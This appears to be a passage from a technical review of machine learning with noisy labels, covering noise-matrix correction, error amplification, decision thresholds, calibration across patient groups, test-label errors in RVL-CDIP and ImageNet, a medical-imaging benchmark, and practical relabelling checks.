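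Suppose all the images are certainly positive, again with ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1. A network that gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 for every image has a corrected loss of −2.29 on the 70% labelled positive and 5.37 on the 30% labelled negative. The average is 0.01, the same as its loss on clean labels. A second network gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 for the images labelled positive and 0.01 for those labelled negative. Its corrected losses are −2.29 and −0.76, which average −1.83. Minimising the corrected loss therefore favours the second network, which is wrong about 30% of the images.

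Liu also works out when correction helps for an input that appears several times with independent labels. He assumes that the network learns the corrected label frequencies exactly. Suppose both flip probabilities are 0.3 and a true positive has three labels, two of them negative. The share of positive labels is 0.33, and correction lowers it to (0.33 − 0.3)/0.4 ≈ 0.08. Correction exaggerates the majority, so it does harm whenever the majority is wrong. At these flip probabilities, the majority is wrong for 21.6% of inputs with three labels but for under 2% of inputs with 25. Even the exact T(x) is therefore of little use for rare inputs, where per-input matrices seem most needed.

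### How small errors grow

Now suppose that the network does not memorise its labels and estimates the noisy posterior fairly well. Recovering the clean posterior requires dividing by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which magnifies any error in the estimate. With both rates at 0.45, the divisor is 0.1. An input with η = 0.6 has a noisy posterior of 0.51. If the network's estimate is 0.49, the corrected value is (0.49 − 0.45)/0.1 = 0.4, so an error of 0.02 has grown to 0.2. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the same error would grow to only 0.033.

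Bae, Shin and colleagues (2024) give a general formula for the error in the clean posterior in *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning*. This error is the inverse of the noise matrix applied to the error in the noisy posterior. Forward correction never computes the inverse, but its classifier has the same error.

More data reduces the error slowly. Estimating a clean posterior near one half to within 0.05 takes about 384 clean labels for similar inputs. When both flip rates are 0.45, the same accuracy requires estimating the noisy posterior to within 0.005, which takes about 38,400 noisy labels.

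Amplification harms probability estimates more than decisions. In the example, the estimate of 0.49 is already on the wrong side of one half, so the input is misclassified with or without the division.

### Other experiments with a known matrix

Bae and colleagues found the same memorisation two years before Feng and colleagues. They prove that forward correction with the true matrix can fit every noisy label if the largest entry in each column is the one for the correct label. Their networks fitted every noisy label on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise.

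They propose a different use of the matrix, called RENT, which repeatedly resamples the training set, favouring examples whose labels are probably right. Each example's weight is the network's estimate of the probability that the recorded label is the true class, divided by its estimate of the probability that this label would be recorded. In the example above, where the network gives a probability of 0.8 that the true class is positive, an image labelled positive has a weight of 0.8/0.58 ≈ 1.38, and one labelled negative has a weight of 0.2/0.42 ≈ 0.48. The table shows test accuracies.

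| Matrix and use | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% to similar classes | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matrix | 73.4% | 46.6% | 69.7% | 18.5% |
| True matrix, forward correction | 76.7% | 57.4% | 70.7% | 22.0% |
| *Dual T* estimate, forward correction | 79.9% | 71.8% | 77.7% | 23.4% |
| True matrix, RENT | 79.8% | 66.8% | 78.4% | 24.0% |
| *Dual T* estimate, RENT | 82.0% | 74.6% | 80.0% | 27.1% |

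The true matrix usually did better than no matrix, which is a more favourable result than Feng and colleagues found. But the *Dual T* estimate beat the true matrix in seven of eight settings with forward correction, and in all eight with RENT. No estimate can be more accurate than the true matrix, so the advantage must have another source. The preliminary round of training that estimation requires may leave the network in a better state, or errors in the estimate may happen to slow memorisation. Under either explanation, these classifier accuracies are a poor guide to the quality of a matrix.

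Experiments on text also found little benefit. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BERT to classify news articles and film reviews whose labels contained artificial errors. They also used news in Hausa and Yorùbá that simple rules had labelled, for example by looking for the names of African countries. They gave one method the true matrix and stopped training when accuracy on held-out noisy labels peaked. The best noise-handling method beat plain training by less than 4 points with artificial errors and less than 1.5 points with errors made by the rules, and no method was consistently best.

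Early stopping should have limited memorisation here, so memorisation is probably not the only reason the true matrix helped so little. Some of the artificial noise was symmetric and left the best decision unchanged, so correction had little to improve. The rule-made errors probably depend on the words in each text, but their "true" matrix was only an average over all texts. *Task-Adaptive Pre-Training for Boosting Learning With Noisy Labels* (2022) also used true matrices and found that noise handling began to help at high noise levels, while additional pretraining for the task helped more consistently.

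The worst result comes from photographs of ostracods, tiny crustaceans. In *Noisy Ostracods*, Hu, Hong and colleagues (2024) derived a matrix from experts' corrections to the labels. Training with it reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for plain training. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the matrix method used only 51 of the 78 genera. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors are not class-conditional. That seems unlikely to explain a 12-point drop, since only 320 of the 14,320 checked images needed a different label. For common genera the matrix must be close to the identity, so correcting with it should change little. The rows for rare genera are estimated from very few images, and either these rows or some detail of the training may have caused the drop.

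None of these experiments reports results for a true matrix that differs from input to input.

### The case for correction

Researchers who estimate matrices can reply that the problem is memorisation, which other techniques can limit. Feng and colleagues' results partly support this reply. When they trained only a linear classifier on frozen pretrained features, correction with the true matrix improved accuracy, most clearly at high noise. It improved calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, more consistently.

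They also combined forward correction with pretraining and mixup. The figures are accuracies, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% to similar classes | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.8 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 85.0 | 69.0 |
| Forward correction | 86.8 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 87.2 | 69.8 |
| Mixup | 95.6 | 87.1 | 71.6 | – | 71.3 |
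| Combination, frozen features | 88.1 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 80.2 | 61.9 |
| Combination, whole network trained | 95.6 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 93.1 | 72.2 |
| DivideMix | 96.1 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 74.8 |

Feng and colleagues call the combination fully competitive with sample selection, which is generous because DivideMix beats it in every column, although the frozen version beats DivideMix at 90% symmetric noise, with 82.5% against 76.0%. More importantly, the table has no row for pretraining and mixup without the matrix. Mixup alone matches the combination at 20% noise and comes within two points at 50%, so the matrix may have contributed little.

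*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* tested VolMinNet, a method that estimates a single noise matrix, and found that smaller errors in the matrix usually went with higher accuracy under symmetric noise. But heavier noise makes both the matrix estimate and the classifier worse, so the link need not be causal.

The better argument is that some users need the probabilities or the error rates themselves. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* lists conformal prediction, fair classification from biased labels and the training of image generators on noisy labels. Selecting examples does not supply the error rates these methods need. Feng and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 image between one and ten labels and compared correction using the true matrix with a perfect selector that kept only correct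 labels. Correction approached the selector's accuracy as the number of labels grew, and its probabilities were markedly better calibrated. The setup favours selection, because a perfect selector reveals the true class of every image it keeps, whereas a matrix gives only error rates.

### A comparison that would settle it

To settle the question, researchers could train the same classifier on the same noisy labels four times, with the true T(x), an estimated T(x), the average matrix and no matrix. Each version would start from the same features and get the same amount of tuning on held-out noisy labels. They would repeat this with a linear classifier on frozen features, a full network stopped early and a full network trained to the end, and measure both accuracy and calibration.

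A test would need artificial noise, because repeat labels for a photograph reveal only one row of its T(x) and forward correction uses every row. Error rates should depend on something visible, such as blur, and be high enough to change the best decision for a known share of inputs. The designers would also have to calculate every row of T(x) from the image alone. If they generated only the row for the true class, as some existing procedures do, supplying the matrix could reveal that class.

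If the true T(x) did no better than the average matrix, there would be little reason to estimate a matrix for each input. If the true T(x) clearly beat the average matrix but the estimated T(x) did not, better estimation would be worth pursuing. The result may well differ between the linear classifier and the fully trained network, since only the network can easily memorise its labels.

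## How far classifiers trained on crowdsourced and web labels can be trusted

People who hold the five views also disagree because they have different uses of a classifier in mind. The guarantees for ignoring the noise mostly cover picking the most likely class. Researchers who estimate noise matrices usually want the probabilities of the clean labels, and those who search for wrong labels mostly report accuracy. A classifier trained on noisy labels can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

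### Acting at a threshold other than one half

Purely instance-dependent noise, which flips both classes' labels with the same probability f(x), does not change which of two classes is more likely. But many decisions depend on how likely a class is. A screening programme might recall patients whenever their chance of disease exceeds 10%, which is the right rule if missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

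Menon and colleagues work out what the noise does to such a threshold. The noisy posterior is η̃(x) = f(x) + (1 − 2f(x))η(x). Putting a clean threshold t in place of η(x) gives the matching threshold on η̃:

η(x) > t exactly when η̃(x) > t + f(x)(1 − 2t)

The last term is zero when t is one half, so that threshold stays the same for every input. At t = 0.1 the matching threshold is 0.1 + 0.8f(x). If 5% of labels flip for sharp X-rays and 30% for blurred ones, it is 0.14 for the sharp images and 0.34 for the blurred ones. A fixed cut-off therefore treats the two kinds of patient differently:

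| Fixed cut-off on η̃ | Sharp X-rays: recall if η is above | Blurred X-rays: recall if η is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | recall everyone |
| 0.14 | 0.10 | recall everyone |
| 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

With a cut-off of 0.14, the programme recalls every patient with a blurred X-ray, even those who are certainly healthy, because their noisy posterior never falls below 0.3. Raising the cut-off to 0.34 fixes this but misses patients with sharp X-rays whose risk is as high as 32%. Ranking the patients and recalling the top few hundred has a similar problem, because a healthy patient with a blurred X-ray scores 0.30, while a patient with a sharp X-ray and a 25% risk scores only 0.275.

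Leaving the cut-off at 0.1 flags too many patients here rather than too few, but only because the flip probabilities are equal. In general, the matching threshold is ρ₋(x) + (1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x))t. If labellers miss 30% of true cases and never raise a false alarm, the matching threshold for t = 0.1 is 0.07. A programme that kept the cut-off at 0.1 would then miss patients whose true risk is between 10% and 14%.

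Balanced accuracy has the same weakness. With two classes, the best classifier by this measure predicts "positive" when η exceeds the share of examples that are truly positive. Under class-conditional noise, the matching threshold on η̃ is the share of noisy labels that are positive, which can be counted from the data. Menon and colleagues show that this threshold fails when the noise varies with the input. Caps on the error rate for chosen classes also fail when set using noisy labels, as in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues.

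### Probabilities, and groups with worse labels

A classifier that has learned η̃ exactly looks perfectly calibrated on held-out noisy labels, however far η̃ is from η. For example, 70% of the inputs it scores at 0.7 have positive noisy labels, regardless of how many are truly positive.

A small set of verified labels only partly solves this problem. In the X-ray example, a score of 0.68 means a true probability of 0.70 for a sharp image and 0.95 for a blurred one. If sharp and blurred images are equally common at that score, recalibration replaces 0.68 with 0.825, which is correct on average but too high for sharp images and too low for blurred ones. Recalibrating each kind separately would work, but someone has to know that sharpness matters and have enough verified labels for each kind.

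The harm can fall on particular groups of people. Suppose doctors miss 10% of cases in one group of patients and 40% in another, with no false positives, and the images reveal which group a patient belongs to. A classifier that learns η̃ gives a patient with a true risk of 50% a score of 0.45 in the first group and 0.30 in the second. It looks calibrated in both groups when tested against the same doctors' labels, because the missed cases are labelled healthy. Equalizing the measured error rates across the groups would not fix this, since those rates come from the same labels. Boeschoten and colleagues (2020), cited by Chew and colleagues, found that fairness assessments can mislead when the target is an error-prone stand-in for the true outcome.

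### Errors in the test labels

The CIFAR accuracies in earlier sections were measured on clean test labels. In practice, the only available test labels often come from the same source as the training labels, so accuracy measured on them can understate the harm that label noise does to the classifier.

Suppose there are two classes, and annotators are wrong 80% of the time on 5% of inputs and right 95% of the time on the rest. One model is perfect. Another copies the annotators' usual mistake on the 5% and is right everywhere else, so its true accuracy is 95%. Against the annotators' labels, they score

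- perfect model: 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 91.25%
- copying model: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 94.25%

The worse model scores 3 points higher than the perfect one, and a larger test set would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Of the labels, 8.75% are wrong. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over all inputs, the perfect model would still score 91.25%, but the other would score 87.1%, so the test would rank them correctly.

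Noisy test labels can misrank two imperfect models even if the most common label is right for every input. When the true class is certain, a mistake on x lowers measured accuracy by only 1 − 2f(x) times as much as it lowers true accuracy. A model that misclassifies 10% of inputs, all of them hard ones with f = 0.4, loses 2 points of measured accuracy. A model that misclassifies only 4%, all of them easy ones with f = 0.05, loses 3.6 points, so it scores lower despite making fewer mistakes.

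#### A document benchmark

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found copying on a large scale. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents, consists of 400,000 pages from tobacco lawsuits in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. The best published accuracy on it is 98.8%. Over about two years, seven student volunteers checked every page against written criteria and found that about 10.5% of the labels were faulty. About half of the pages with faulty labels fit none of the categories. The share of faulty labels ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters, and most of the relabelled letters were in fact memos.

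Larson and Leach then trained LayoutLMv3, a model that reads a page's text, layout and image, on the original labels. Of the 1,166 test pages given a new category, it predicted the old label for 75.8% and the corrected one for 15.7%. A linear classifier using word frequencies predicted the old label for 56.8%.

Correcting the test labels also changed the ranking. On the original labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8%, and a linear classifier on word frequencies and pretrained image features scored 93.1%. After the auditors corrected the labels and removed pages with no single right answer, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.6% and the linear classifier 94.8%. Some of the copying may be recall of particular pages, because 48% of the relabelled test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The corrected labels also depend on criteria that the auditors wrote because the original dataset had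 none, and they admit that the line between letters and memos is often unclear.

The test set also understated how much the training errors hurt the model on documents from other sources. Retraining LayoutLMv3 with corrected training labels raised its accuracy from 94.6% to 97.5% on the test set with corrected labels, and from 83.7% to 97.2% on 1,002 documents from other sources. Nearly all of the gain on the outside documents came from handwritten pages. Models trained on the original labels recognised between 16% and 31% of these pages, and the retrained models recognised 93%. Handwritten pages make up 18% of the outside documents but only about 6% of the test set. With the test set's proportions, the gain from handwriting would have been about 4 points, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the mix of documents being classified.

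#### ImageNet

In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten test sets and showed that label errors in them can change model rankings, as Guo recounts. Later relabelling suggests that the changes on ImageNet are modest.

Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models on their new labels, leaving out images that show none of the classes. The four supervised models gained 0.05 to 1.2 points, while three multimodal language models gained 5 to 6. The supervised models probably gained less partly because they had learned patterns in ImageNet's original labels and lost some credit for matching them. The new scoring also raises scores by accepting any labelled object in the picture. The top two models kept their places, but the third fell to fifth, in a group separated by about two points.

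Guo studied ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model could not classify. According to Volkov and colleagues' relabelling, 32% of its ImageNet images had no correct label in the answer key. Yet rescoring models against the classes actually present changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2) and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. Errors in test labels seem to matter most when comparing models with similar scores, or when comparing models that learned from the flawed labels with models that did not.

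### A medical-imaging benchmark

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, from December 2025, compares plain training with ten methods designed for noisy labels. Its benchmark, LNMBench, has seven datasets from six types of medical imaging. Every method used the same 50-layer network, and each result is an average over three runs.

| Dataset | Images in the collection | Task | Source of label errors |
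|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 107,180 patches of colon tissue | 9 classes, roughly balanced | artificial |
| DermaMNIST | 10,015 skin lesions | 7 diagnoses | artificial |
| BloodMNIST | 17,092 blood cells | cell type | artificial |
| OrganCMNIST | 23,660 CT slices | 11 organs | artificial |
| DRTiD | 3,100 retinal photographs | 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | community health workers |
| Kaggle DR+ | 88,702 retinal photographs | the same 5 grades | clinical grading |
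| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays | 5 conditions | automatic extraction from radiology reports |

The artificial noise affects 20%, 50% or 90% of labels. For the instance-dependent kind, the team trained a network on the clean test set and applied it to each training image. They then drew the wrong label from the network's probabilities for the classes other than the true one. The wrong labels are therefore plausible, but each image's error rate is random, as in Xia and colleagues' procedure. Using the test set to generate noise also leaks some test information into the training labels.

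The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the last five training passes. VolMinNet estimates a single noise matrix. SCE uses a loss that tolerates wrong labels, and CDR restricts the parameters that seem to fit them. DISC selects examples and relabels some of the rest.

| Method | PathMNIST, 50% instance-dependent | DermaMNIST, 20% instance-dependent | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
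| Plain training | 56.5 | 80.0 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| VolMinNet | 54.0 | 71.2 | 47.5 | 54.2 | 28.6 |
| SCE | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 40.5 |
| CDR | 59.1 | 82.0 | 50.8 | 67.9 | 38.0 |
| Co-Teaching | 86.5 | 73.1 | 38.3 | 62.4 | 35.3 |
| DISC | 82.1 | 79.5 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 31.4 |
| DivideMix | 82.4 | 66.7 | 41.1 | 54.0 | 21.2 |

On the balanced tissue images with artificial label errors, the three selection methods beat plain training by 25 to 30 points. On all three datasets with real errors, they did worse than plain training, so anyone who chose a method based on the artificial errors would have chosen badly for the real ones. The benchmark provides little evidence about per-input matrices, because both of its matrix methods assume class-conditional noise.

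#### Rare classes

Class imbalance explains part of the failure. On DermaMNIST with 20% noise, Co-Teaching kept almost every correctly labelled image of the most common diagnosis. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled image of two other diagnoses, and its accuracy on both was zero. Correct labels in these classes had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset, so the small-loss rule treated them as errors.

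To isolate the cause, the team removed images from PathMNIST until its largest class had 100 times as many as its smallest. On the balanced version with 20% instance-dependent noise, Co-Teaching beat plain training in every class. On the imbalanced version, it still won overall, 87.6% to 82.5%, but did worse than plain training on the rare classes. The imbalanced dataset is also smaller, but this is good evidence that imbalance causes much of the harm.

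Overall accuracy can completely hide such a failure. On DRTiD, DISC's accuracy of 45.2% is close to that of plain training, but it correctly classified almost no images outside a single grade, which makes it unusable for a screening programme.

#### Choosing when to stop

Most papers on noisy labels report either the best test accuracy reached during training or the average test accuracy at the end of training. In practice, nobody can pick the best epoch without clean labels, so LNMBench also reports test accuracy at the epoch that scores best on noisy validation labels.

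Choosing the training epoch with noisy labels often works. On PathMNIST with 50% instance-dependent noise, plain training peaked at 76.6% and ended at 56.5%, and the epoch chosen this way scored 76.3%. On DRTiD, plain training scored 59.4% with the same procedure, higher than any of the ten methods did.

Using noisy validation labels to choose a training epoch fails when wrong predictions match those labels. With 90% noise on BloodMNIST, plain training had 2.8% accuracy at the chosen epoch and 17.4% at its best epoch. On DRTiD, Co-Teaching had 36.9% at the chosen epoch and 48.2% at its best. Small differences in these results deserve caution because some entries are impossible. For DivideMix on BloodMNIST at 50% noise, the reported accuracy is 90.5% at the chosen epoch but 85.0% at the best epoch, which by definition cannot be lower.

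The benchmark's team also modified DISC, adding softened labels early in training, a noise-tolerant loss term and a separate selection threshold for each class. Its final accuracies rose to 57.2%, 68.5% and 40.7% on the three real datasets, the highest of any method. But when the team used noisy validation labels to choose the epoch, plain training was still about a percentage point more accurate on DRTiD.

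### What a practitioner can check

Someone with a noisy dataset can learn a lot by asking better-qualified people to relabel a small part of it, but what they learn depends on how they choose that part.

If about 10% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 400 inputs estimates the overall error rate with a margin of about 3 percentage points. The true margin may be wider, because reviewers of a sample can miss systematic errors. For RVL-CDIP's training pages, Larson and Leach had earlier estimated an error rate of 8.1% from a sample of 16,000, not counting pages that fit several categories. The full review found 9.0%, a larger gap than chance would explain. They suggest that people who work through a whole category see more of its borderline cases.

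Relabelling the inputs on which a model has least confidence in the recorded label finds errors much faster than relabelling at random. When Guo ranked ImageNet's validation images this way, using the average of 66 classifiers, 58% of the lowest-ranked 3.8% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of all images. Such a sample cannot give the overall error rate, and it misses most of the errors. Guo's contained only about a fifth of the wrong labels, and about 9% of the labels on the remaining images were wrong.

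Model confidence is least useful for finding label errors that the model has learned to reproduce. Larson and Leach point out that confidence-based methods assume errors are rare, whereas RVL-CDIP's recur in the same way throughout the dataset, so a trained model is confident in the wrong labels. It is therefore better to check a sample of inputs from every confidence level and weight the results by the number of inputs at each level. This gives an overall error rate and shows whether high-confidence labels can be trusted.

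The same applies to subgroups. Two hundred inputs per group give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points around an error rate of 10%. But if only 5% of patients are ill, a random 200 include about ten true cases, too few to tell whether doctors miss 10% of cases or 40%. The sample has to include extra patients who are likely to be ill, again with weights to correct for the oversampling. Even then, it can reveal differences only between groups recorded in the data.

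A relabelled sample is also useful for testing the classifier itself:

- Among the inputs whose label changed, count how often the classifier predicts the old label. A high share means that its accuracy on noisy test labels is inflated, as it was for LayoutLMv3.
- Take inputs with scores just above and below the cut-off and count the true positives in each group. If the rule is to act at a 10% risk, about 10% should be positive among sharp X-rays and among blurred ones. With 200 inputs per group, the margin is again about 4 points.
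- Compare models on the corrected labels. This takes more data than the other checks. If exactly one of two models is right on 5% of inputs, detecting a difference of one point takes about 1,900 relabelled inputs.

All of these checks assume that the new labels are right. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can leave errors in place or add new ones. It argues that this would not change the ranking of detection methods if relabelling errors are independent of the method. Independence seems doubtful for a method that mostly flags hard inputs, where people make more mistakes. Agreement between relabellers is also weak evidence that a label is right when they all look at the same misleading image. For a blurred X-ray, a later scan or the patient's eventual diagnosis is a better check than another reader's opinion.
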